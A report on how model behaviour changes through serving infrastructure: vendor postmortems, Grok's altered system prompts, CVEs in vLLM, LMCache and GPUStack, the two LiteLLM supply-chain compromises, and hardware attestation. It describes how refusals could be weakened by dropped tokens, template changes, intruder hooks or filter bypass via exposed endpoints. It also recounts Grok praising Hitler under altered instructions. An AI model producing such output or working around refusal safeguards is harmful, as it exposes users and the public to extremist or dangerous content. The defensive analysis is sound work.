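Benchmarks can also miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, it lowers a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, even if it ruins every affected response. On a 500-question test where the model normally scores 80%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. The routing fault would not have appeared at all in a benchmark run on a separate test system. Anthropic has since said that it has developed more sensitive quality evaluations and that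 it will run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Some engineers thought evaluations were the wrong tool. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn points to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct answer. Such a test could in principle catch an engine that drops the top token, without prompting the model. The test would have to run on a TPU with the right batch size, though, because the faulty code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

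Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't see the replies people were complaining about. Confidentiality and integrity conflict here, because rules that stop staff from reading prompts also make it harder for them to notice that the model is running badly. The conflict is presumably greater on services such as Bedrock's newer engine, where nobody can log in to the machines.

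### Grok's system prompt

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had much more visible effects. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or publish the altered text. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

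xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Grok was instructed not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI identified the harmful lines by removing instructions and testing the results. It concluded that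 those lines had led Grok to copy extremist views from earlier posts in a thread instead of refusing or answering responsibly.

The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then froze the bot's account on X, but people could still use Grok in its private chat tab, KEYT reported. xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Musk had earlier said that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts, but this can't fully explain the incident, because some of the Nazi references appeared in replies to people who had not asked for them. xAI's fuller account is plausible and fits the earlier experiments in which a system prompt changed refusal rates without any change to the weights, but xAI is the only source for it.

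The July incident also exposed a weakness in the remedy xAI had adopted in May. Willison found that the instruction about offending people did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and nothing guaranteed that it matched the prompt in use. Outsiders can criticise a published prompt, but they still have to trust the host that it is the one the model receives.

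Later that month, xAI changed the prompt again because Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said. The new text, which Willison found on GitHub, instructed the model to rely on its own analysis instead.

### Reports from other services and from 2026

Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. This time the weights and the inference engine were working normally. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the cause was three changes to the software that sits between the user and the model:

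- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long delays were making the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began deleting Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
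- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. It removed the instruction on April 20.

The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic tested the length limit internally for weeks and saw no problems. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so two people using the same weights on the same day could get noticeably different results.

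Anthropic said in the same post that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true only if lowering the default effort setting doesn't count as degrading the model, because Anthropic switched the default to medium after its own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results. It told users why it made the change.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large cause. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and stopped using it. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose had also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. To narrow the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off.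 It also gave users a better way to report a bad conversation, which let engineers trace the conversation to the machine that produced it. This partly avoids Anthropic's privacy problem, because the user chooses to share the conversation.

OpenAI's investigation missed a fault that was in the Codex program on users' own computers rather than on OpenAI's servers. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, traced it to a version released on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the fault in January 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

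Under heavy load, the coding service of Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5, gave some users garbled text and endless repetition. Engineers saw nothing wrong when they ran the same requests on a test system, but when they imitated real traffic, 3 to 5 requests in every 10,000 failed. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the company splits each request between machines that process the prompt and machines that write the reply. When a request ended early, the reply machines could reassign its memory to a new request while the prompt machines were still writing old data into it. A separate bug let the engine start calculating before the data it needed had finished loading.

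Zhipu now detects such failures through speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and letting the model accept or reject them. The model rejects most guesses when its output is garbled and accepts nearly all of them when it is stuck in a loop. Zhipu stops a reply when the acceptance figures become too low or too high. This monitoring doesn't require anyone to read the conversation, so it could work even where privacy rules prevent staff from doing so.

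### Which faults become public

These reports show that ordinary engineering changes can alter a model's behaviour, and they explain the mechanisms in more detail than any outside audit could. They can't show how often this happens, because companies choose what to publish unless a law requires them to report. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. OpenAI gave less detail in May 2026, when the head of Codex announced on X that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5. Editor J (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, found no formal postmortem and no description of the two issues.

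IsDown, a firm that monitors online services, warns about its own counts in its *AI Systems Status Report* (2026), noting that a company with many published incidents may simply be more open than its competitors. Independent hosts of open models are largely missing from the record, although they have less information than a developer to help them notice a fault, so a host that downloads a model and serves it badly may never find out.

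Most of the investigations also began with complaints, so the record over-represents faults that users can see. Programmers quickly notice when a coding tool forgets what it was doing. They are much less likely to report that it has become more willing to help with a cyberattack, because most never ask it to, and those who do have no reason to complain when it helps.

### Lost quality and lost safety

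None of these companies published refusal rates from before and after a fault. Anthropic's 3% drop in 2026 came from an evaluation it ran while investigating coding quality, and its 2025 figures count affected requests, not harmful replies. The Grok incidents are the clearest evidence of lost safety, because anyone on X could read the replies, but xAI did not say what share of them was harmful. Zhipu's monitoring would not detect a loss of safety like this, because a fluent answer to a request the model should have refused resembles normal output.

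Some of the faults could plausibly have affected refusals. Qi and colleagues showed that safety training works largely through the first few tokens of a reply. If the most likely first token begins a refusal and the engine drops it, the model has to start some other way and may go on to answer. OpenAI's engineers found that an update had added two newlines around the description of the model's tools, and concluded that this did not affect performance. Chat template changes of similar size have defeated refusal in small open models, as described earlier. Codex's model may well be more robust than those, but OpenAI mentioned no test of refusals in its published investigation.

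A rare fault could also matter more for safety than for quality. A fault that affects 0.8% of coding requests makes little difference to most users. But a person seeking harmful help can keep trying in new conversations, and after 100 attempts would have about a 55% chance of having reached a faulty server. This would help them only if the fault weakens refusal. A host could check with a paired test like Kaya's, but it would have to test the faulty servers directly, because in ordinary traffic the other 99.2% of replies would hide the effect.

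## Vulnerabilities and compromised releases in serving software

Most of the faults in those postmortems began with a change by the host's own staff, but an intruder who breaks into an inference server can make similar changes on purpose. Code that an intruder runs inside the inference engine has the engine's permissions, so it can do anything the engine can. It can copy the weights, record conversations, edit prompts and replies, or attach a hook that suppresses refusals without a jailbreak.

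An intruder's powers depend on which program they break into. An intruder in a gateway can read and alter traffic and steal the keys to several model providers, but cannot reach the weights of models that run elsewhere. An intruder in an inference engine can steal the weights too. One who breaks into the software that manages a GPU cluster can decide which models the whole cluster runs.

### Flaws disclosed in 2026

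Researchers and companies record known software flaws in a shared catalogue under CVE numbers. The table lists six flaws from 2026 that could give an outsider control of the machines that serve a model. LMCache stores the intermediate values an inference engine computes for earlier text so the engine can reuse them. LMDeploy is an inference engine, and GPUStack manages clusters of GPUs.

| Software | Flaw | Affected versions | What an attacker needs | Fixed version |
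|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | Permission to send images | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22807 | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | Influence over the model files that the host loads | 0.14.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | Influence over the model files that the host loads | 0.18.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | 0.3.9 to before 0.5.6 | A network connection to its service | 0.5.6 |
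| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | 0.15.0 and possibly earlier | A way to send messages as another server in the cluster | 0.16.0 |
| GPUStack | CVE-2026-102895 | Before 2.2.2 | A network connection, if the host uses a certain common setup | 2.2.2 |

The GPUStack flaw gives an attacker an administrator's rights, and the other five can let an attacker run code on the server. Both outcomes are about as serious as a flaw in server software can be. The main practical difference between the flaws is how easily an attacker can meet the conditions in the fourth column.

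### A leaked memory address in vLLM

vLLM relies on outside libraries to decode images for models that accept them. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM responded to an invalid image by returning the library's full error message, which included an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who finds a memory bug doesn't know which address to target. The leaked address cut the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could then use a separate bug in the JPEG 2000 image decoder to run code on the server.

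The leak alone would have done little harm, but it made the decoder bug much easier to exploit. The decoder comes from other projects, OpenCV and FFmpeg, so a host could have reviewed every line of vLLM and still missed the decoder bug.

A fix can take months to reach everyone who runs the software. The flaw entered NVD on February 2, 2026. Red Hat, which sells several AI products that contain vLLM, was still updating the NVD record with new security updates for the flaw on June 29.

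### Code that comes with a model

Some models need custom Python code to run, which their publishers put in the same online folder as the weights. This code could do anything on the host's server, so vLLM has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that lets the host forbid it. Three flaws in five months let such code run even when the host had forbidden it.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) covers the vulnerability published in January. While identifying the type of model it was loading, vLLM ran some of the code in the model's folder without checking the setting. This happened at server startup, before vLLM accepted any requests, so the attacker didn't need an account with the host or even a connection to it.

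The flaw published in March was simpler. According to NVD, two of the files vLLM uses to run particular models had the permission permanently switched on, which overrode a host's explicit refusal. A host that installed version 0.14.0 to fix January's flaw was therefore still exposed if it loaded a model that used either file.

In June, NVD published another flaw in vLLM, which version 0.22.0 fixed. One of vLLM's security checks was an "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimised mode. Anyone could publish a malicious model that exploited this, but only hosts using that mode were at risk.

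These flaws could let a model's publisher take over the host, whereas trust problems between developers and hosts usually concern what a host might do to a model. The risk is greatest for hosts that download builds from strangers, such as volunteers who quantize models. Because the setting failed repeatedly, a host has good reason to treat any unfamiliar model as a program that might be malicious, even with the setting off.

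### Services that trust whoever can reach them

Large hosts often split the work for one request across several machines, as Zhipu does, and these machines need to exchange data quickly. Programmers sometimes assume that only trusted machines can connect, and leave out checks they would include in a public service.

LMCache had this flaw in its multiprocess mode, in which the cache runs as a separate service. It read incoming messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickled message can contain instructions that Python carries out while reading it, so pickle is safe only for data from a trusted source. LMCache unpickled each message before the request handler ran, according to vuln.today, a site that tracks vulnerabilities. The official container images (ready-made packages of the program) also run as root, the account with the most privileges, so an attacker can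 do more damage.

The LMCache flaw matters only if the host has made the service reachable from other machines. No fix existed when The Hacker News published *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) in October, but one is now available. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated October 16, gives 0.5.6 as the first unaffected version, and vuln.today also lists the flaw as patched.

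LMDeploy had almost the same problem. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* explains that LMDeploy checked whether each message from another server was of the expected type, but only after unpickling it, which was too late. The developers replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data, according to the record at MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue.

An earlier flaw in LMCache affects the model's answers rather than control of the server. LMCache labelled images and other media with a 16-bit code with only 65,536 possible values, so two different images could get the same label. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) warns that such a collision can poison cache entries. The engine could then answer a question about one image using values it had computed for another. The attack is difficult and requires access to the machine, and in July the project had not yet accepted a proposed fix.

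The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists the GPUStack flaw among vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, according to *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) by the security company Suriq. Many hosts put a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on, in front of their software. If the proxy ran on the same machine as GPUStack, anyone could become an administrator, presumably because GPUStack treated outside requests as local. Suriq advises hosts to install the update, revoke any API keys they don't recognise and replace their cloud credentials. The update alone would not remove an intruder who had already created a key.

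Gateways have also had flaws in their login checks. LiteLLM fixed one (CVE-2026-42208) that affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 and could let an attacker's input change a database query in the code that verifies customers' keys. Version 1.84.0 addressed another that could let someone reach protected management functions without logging in, but only in deployments that met three conditions.

### Endpoints on the open internet

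Several of these flaws are dangerous only if strangers can connect to the server, and many servers let them. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, a VPN provider, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% of them had HTTP authentication, a login check on web requests.

This figure may overstate the number of vulnerable servers, because some of the endpoints may have used another kind of access control, been public on purpose, or been decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Mysterium also sells a security product, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Still, the count is high enough to show that leaving an AI service open is a common mistake.

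An open endpoint can weaken safety even if its software has no flaws. If a host runs its misuse filters in a gateway but leaves the inference engine behind it reachable from the internet, anyone who connects directly to the engine can use the model without the filters. The gateway also won't log the conversation.

### LiteLLM in March

A host that keeps its servers private and installs every update can still get malicious code from an update. This happened twice in 2026 to people who installed the gateway program LiteLLM. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it holds keys and is widely used. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, puts its downloads at over 95 million a month.

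The March compromise of LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, which attackers had compromised on March 19. On March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM believes that they used credentials stolen through Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises to a campaign that also hit other developer tools.

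According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers appear to have uploaded these versions without going through the official release process. They did not alter LiteLLM's public source code. The malware searched each machine for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts, databases and remote logins, and sent them to a web address chosen to look like one of LiteLLM's.

LiteLLM says the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more believable, partly because PyPI runs the service. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the compromised versions. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000 installations, even if every one was a compromised version.

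Many of the 119,000 downloads probably came from automated systems that repeatedly install the same software, so the number of victims is much smaller. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce (Markovic, 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*). These links do not show that the attackers got into the companies' systems.

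### LiteLLM in October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks. In October, attackers took over the new process and used it to publish malware.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the break-in to May 27, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a master key in a public code repository. The key gave access to an experimental platform where AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and decided to revoke the keys it contained, but nobody revoked the master key.

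On October 10, attackers used it to enter the platform and took an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on its permissions, so it gave the attackers the owner's rights over every repository. GitHub also treats such tokens as having passed two-factor login, so it did not require a second factor before sensitive changes. The attackers then stole the tokens of two engineers.

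On October 21, the attackers tried to change the release process so that it would fetch the package from their own repository. They couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the malicious source was in an account called "Berri-AI", which differs from LiteLLM's real account, "BerriAI", only by the hyphen.

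A release normally needs approval from a special account that works only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attackers had stolen two identities, so they met this requirement by starting the release with one and approving it with the other. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have been used to remove the stricter rule, so that rule might not have stopped the attackers either.

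The malicious version, 1.107.0, reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. The attackers deleted records of the release about 15 minutes later. At 12:06, Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack, but LiteLLM's staff learned of the bad release only shortly before 13:00. Removing the Docker images (copies of the program packaged with everything it needs to run) took longest because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them.

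| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Route to users | Direct upload with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's own release process |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI), about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker image | Clean | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Malware | Credential stealer | Credential stealer and backdoor |

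*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that the October malware collected cloud credentials, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the model providers' keys stored in LiteLLM's database. It ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. On a machine that also ran vLLM, which is written largely in Python, starting the inference engine would have triggered it. The backdoor contacted a server every hour and ran whatever code the attackers had put there.

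LiteLLM's first account of the attack was partly wrong. On the first day, Markovic reported that LiteLLM suspected the intruders had used a recently patched vulnerability and had found the GitHub tokens in its logs. Two days later, Jensen and Wang instead attributed the attack to the leaked master key.

### What a signature proves

Software publishers sign their releases so that users can detect tampering. The publisher computes a hash of the file and uses a private key, which only the publisher should have, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature against the file they received. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone with access to the private key signed it, but not that the signer knew what was in it.

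LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives a project's release process a new short-lived credential for each upload, so there is no long-lasting password to steal. PyPI can then provide an attestation, a signed record of how a release was published. According to PyPI, users can check these records to spot a release that bypassed a project's usual process. Such a check could have exposed the direct uploads in March.

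Checking the signature would not have helped users in October. In LiteLLM's words, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so the file had a valid signature made with the genuine key. The pipeline could not detect that its instructions came from an attacker using an engineer's account, or that the source code came from the wrong repository.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and moved to keyless signing in November. Keyless signing ties each signature to the identity of the process that made it and uses a temporary key, so attackers have no stored key to steal. But an attacker who controls the release process would still get a valid signature.

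Developers can sign models in much the same way. A model usually consists of many files, so the signer lists their hashes and signs the list. The list must include the chat template and configuration files as well as the weights, since changes to either can alter the model's behaviour. A host that checks the signature can be confident that neither the download site nor anyone with access to its storage has changed the files.

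The developer's signature does not match a quantized build, so the host has to rely on a signature from whoever made that build. Even the original publisher's valid signature does not protect against a malicious publisher, who could sign a model that misbehaves only after quantization, like Egashira and colleagues' model. As with a hash, a customer also has to trust that the host loaded the signed files.

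### Whether attackers changed any model's behaviour

No public report of these incidents describes an attacker altering a model's behaviour. Both LiteLLM compromises involved stolen credentials, and the October one also involved a backdoor that could have given the attackers control of infected machines. The GPUStack attackers gained administrator rights. The NVD entries on vLLM describe what an attacker could do, not actual attacks.

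The closest public case is the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, but xAI did not mention a software flaw or a malicious release.

Attackers probably focus on theft partly because stolen keys are easy to use or sell. Jensen and Wang found that the October intruders mainly searched LiteLLM's internal systems for keys to model providers' services. Someone with such a key can use an expensive model at the victim's expense, or misuse it under the victim's name, so the model's developer may suspend the wrong customer.

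The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacker has done this. After a break-in, investigators look for stolen credentials and malicious programs, and none of the published accounts mentions comparing a model's refusals before and after the attack. If an intruder added a line to a system prompt, the effect could be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

An accident at LiteLLM in July shows how hard such changes are to notice. Versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 moved some system messages to a different position in requests from Claude Code to Amazon Bedrock. According to LiteLLM, the replies remained correct, but the move stopped Claude from reusing cached text. Affected customers' daily costs doubled or tripled, and LiteLLM released a fix after six days. If the gateway had rearranged messages in a way that weakened refusals but didn't affect costs, the problem might have lasted much longer.

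### Defences and their limits

Pinning a program to an exact version prevents an automatic update from bringing in malware. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned and took the newest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected by the March attack because its builders had pinned its components. PyPI recommends a lock file, which also records the hash of every package, because the version number alone is not enough. A label alone is not enough for Docker images either, because it can point to a different image from one hour to the next. In October, people who requested the image labelled "latest" got the malware for this reason.

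PyPI also suggests a cooldown, refusing to install any package version until it is a few days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI quarantined the bad versions within three hours. But a cooldown also delays security fixes. A host that waited three days to install the repaired LMCache would have kept running a version with a publicly known critical flaw. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with a scanner that lets urgent fixes through.

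That delay may be getting more dangerous. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can now use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. It plans to give organisations that use a new private registry the fixes for its most severe flaws before it publishes them. This protects those organisations but leaves everyone else running the vulnerable version for longer without knowing about the flaw.

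A host can also depend on fewer outside packages. In May, attackers published a malicious version of the Python library from Mistral, a French AI developer. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the library.

Older model files often use pickle, a format that can run an attacker's code when the file is loaded. The safetensors format, which most publishers now use, removes this risk by storing only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. But it protects only the weight files. The vLLM flaws involved separate code in the same folder, so a host could have loaded safe weights and still been attacked. A safe format also can't prevent a malicious chat template from changing the model's answers, as Fogel and colleagues showed with GGUF files.

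Isolation limits what an intruder can do after getting in. A host can run the engine under an account with few privileges, keep internal services such as LMCache off public networks, and store provider keys on a different machine from the weights. Blocking outgoing connections is particularly useful because the March malware had to send stolen passwords to the attackers and the October backdoor had to fetch its instructions. Neither would have achieved much on a server that could not contact the wider internet. A gateway is harder to protect because it has to contact model providers, but its operator can restrict its outgoing connections to their addresses.

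The same principle applies to access tokens. If LiteLLM had given its experimental platform a token that could only propose changes to one repository, the leaked master key would have been far less useful to an attacker.

Reproducible builds let people detect tampering that signatures can miss. Anyone who builds the program from the same source code, following the same steps, gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent parties can therefore build it themselves and compare the result with the official release. If attackers added something during the release process, the files will differ even if the signature is valid.

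Singh's analysis of the October release found that the malicious code was in the package on PyPI but not in LiteLLM's public source. The release's official tag pointed to source code labeled version 1.108.0, not 1.107.0, and most of the package's source files matched a later state of the code. An automatic comparison of the package with the public source could have detected these discrepancies before anyone installed the package.

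However, the package also contained four small edits that appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases but not in its public source. A tool that flagged every difference would have flagged those clean releases too, and users would probably have learned to ignore it. The comparison is useful only if a project's normal releases match their source exactly. LiteLLM ran a version of this check after March, comparing 20 earlier PyPI releases with its source code, and found that all of them matched.

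Reproducible builds do not help if attackers change the public source code, although other programmers then have a chance to see the change. A customer can use them to check what a release contains, but needs evidence from the machine itself to know which release a host is running.

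## How hardware attestation could prove what a host runs

In hardware attestation, a machine's processor signs a record of the software the machine has loaded, which provides evidence of what the machine is running. That software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the machine. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the core of the operating system cannot read a TEE's memory, and debugging features such as breakpoints don't work inside the TEE. In most of the designs below, the TEE is a whole virtual machine on a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology.

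### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to offer a closed model to a hospital on a cloud company's machines. The developer wants to stop the cloud company from copying the weights, and the hospital wants nobody else to read its patients' records. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a 2026 reference architecture for such deployments, and the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe much the same procedure:

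1. The developer builds a software image with the inference engine, the start-up code and the certificate handling. It leaves out remote logins and unnecessary packages, as NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* recommends.
2. The developer calculates the image's measurement, a hash of its contents, and registers it as an approved value.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management system, with a policy stating which measurements, firmware versions and GPU settings are acceptable.
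4. The cloud company starts the image in a TEE, and the processor measures the image as it loads.
5. A program called a verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Software in the TEE collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and the image, and the hardware signs this evidence together with the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, and disabled security features.
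7. If everything matches, the key management system sends the key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The software there decrypts the weights in protected memory.
8. The hospital's software checks an attestation too. It then encrypts each prompt with a public key from the attestation, and only the TEE has the matching private key.

In simplified form, the signed statement is

report = Sign(m, n, p),

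where m is the measurement, n is the nonce and p is the public key that the software generated inside the TEE. An altered image would give a different m. A report copied from an earlier session would contain the wrong n. If the cloud company replaced p with a key of its own so that it could read the prompts, the signature would no longer match. The signing key ultimately depends on the chip's manufacturer. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company builds a private key into each GPU and never exposes it to software or to the host.

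| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The approved image started on genuine hardware with the required settings | The prompts and replies |
| Cloud company | When requests arrive and how large they are | The weights, prompts and replies |
| Hospital | Its prompts go to a TEE running an image with a particular measurement | The weights, and what the image does unless someone it trusts has inspected the code |

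The cloud company can still switch the machine off, but without the approved image it has only encrypted files. The developer therefore keeps a form of control that it would give up by releasing open weights.

That control depends on how well the key is protected. The cloud company's own key management system is the most convenient place to keep the key, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the company could bypass the policy, and that an intruder in the developer's cloud account could edit it. The developer can instead run a key management system on its own machines, but must then build the system securely and check attestations correctly. For the most dangerous models, the white paper cites a recommendation from RAND, a research organisation, that the key should never leave a TEE.

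The developer also has to withdraw approval from old images. An image containing vLLM 0.14.0, for example, has the image-decoding flaw described earlier. If the policy still accepted that image, an attacker could start it, break in through the flaw and read the decrypted weights.

The start-up measurement does not cover files that the software loads later, such as the weights. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes how a deployment can add them. Software in the TEE calculates the hash h of each new file and combines it with a stored value r:

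new r = H(r, h),

where H is the hash function. The hardware lets software extend r but not rewind it, and includes the result in the signed evidence. A host that loaded an extra adapter could not then remove it from the record.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

A large model needs more than a CPU's TEE, because the GPU does most of the computation. In a white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect the GPU too. The GPU can have its own isolation, encryption and attestation, or the machine can give the CPU's TEE exclusive access to an ordinary GPU. With an ordinary GPU, data travels unencrypted between the two chips, and they write that this approach "is not airtight".

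NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have their own protection. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation and sets up an encrypted channel to it. Intel recommends attesting the processor and GPU together, because the GPU's protection relies on the processor's TEE to manage the data passing between them. Outsiders know less about the GPU's protection than the processor's. NVIDIA had not published full specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed the design from experiments and scattered documents.

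The largest models need several GPUs, and the 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the links between those GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs. Eight B200s together have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters.

A customer can check less about the switches that connect the GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server with eight B300 GPUs that a cloud company can divide among several customers. Two customers could run at the same time on two GPUs each, and each saw only its own GPUs. But the cloud company runs the program that divides the GPUs and sets the routes between them, and attestation covers neither that program nor its routing tables. Encryption should limit what the company could learn by misdirecting traffic, but customers have to trust the company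 to set the routes correctly. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers avoids sharing by requiring a multi-GPU customer to take every GPU in the machine.

Spreading a model over several machines is harder still. Ordinary servers let a GPU exchange data directly with the network card. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. That is awkward for hosts that split each request between machines, as Zhipu does. A new standard called TDISP would let the TEE exchange data securely with GPUs and network cards, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not support it yet. Google, which builds its own AI chips, called TPUs, says its machines attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them.

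### What outsiders can verify in deployed systems

Several companies already run models this way, but they differ in how much an outsider can check.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple said it would publish the software image of every production release, and that phones would send data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. A researcher can therefore examine the server software that a phone accepts, although Apple makes both the phone and the server.

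eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* compares Google's system with Apple's. Google uses it for features on Pixel phones, including summaries of voice recordings. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe what it found after 100 person-days of work. A phone relies on a public key built into its software. Google's internal systems let a server use the matching private key only after they have checked that server's attestation.

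The reviewers concluded that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They consider that risk unavoidable because Google makes the chips that process the data. In November 2025, Google was publishing hashes of its server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

Outsiders can check more of Cohere's encrypted Model Vault. Cohere publishes the source code of the container images and a reproducible build process, and the customer's software checks the attestation result before it sends any data. Customers still have to trust Intel's attestation service, the chips and some closed firmware. Cohere doesn't list the weights as a separate component to verify, so it is easier for a customer to confirm which software is running than which version of the model.

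| System | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Published software images and a public log of measurements | Apple's hardware and the phone's own software |
| Google Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Published hashes of server programs | Google's internal checks and its TPUs |
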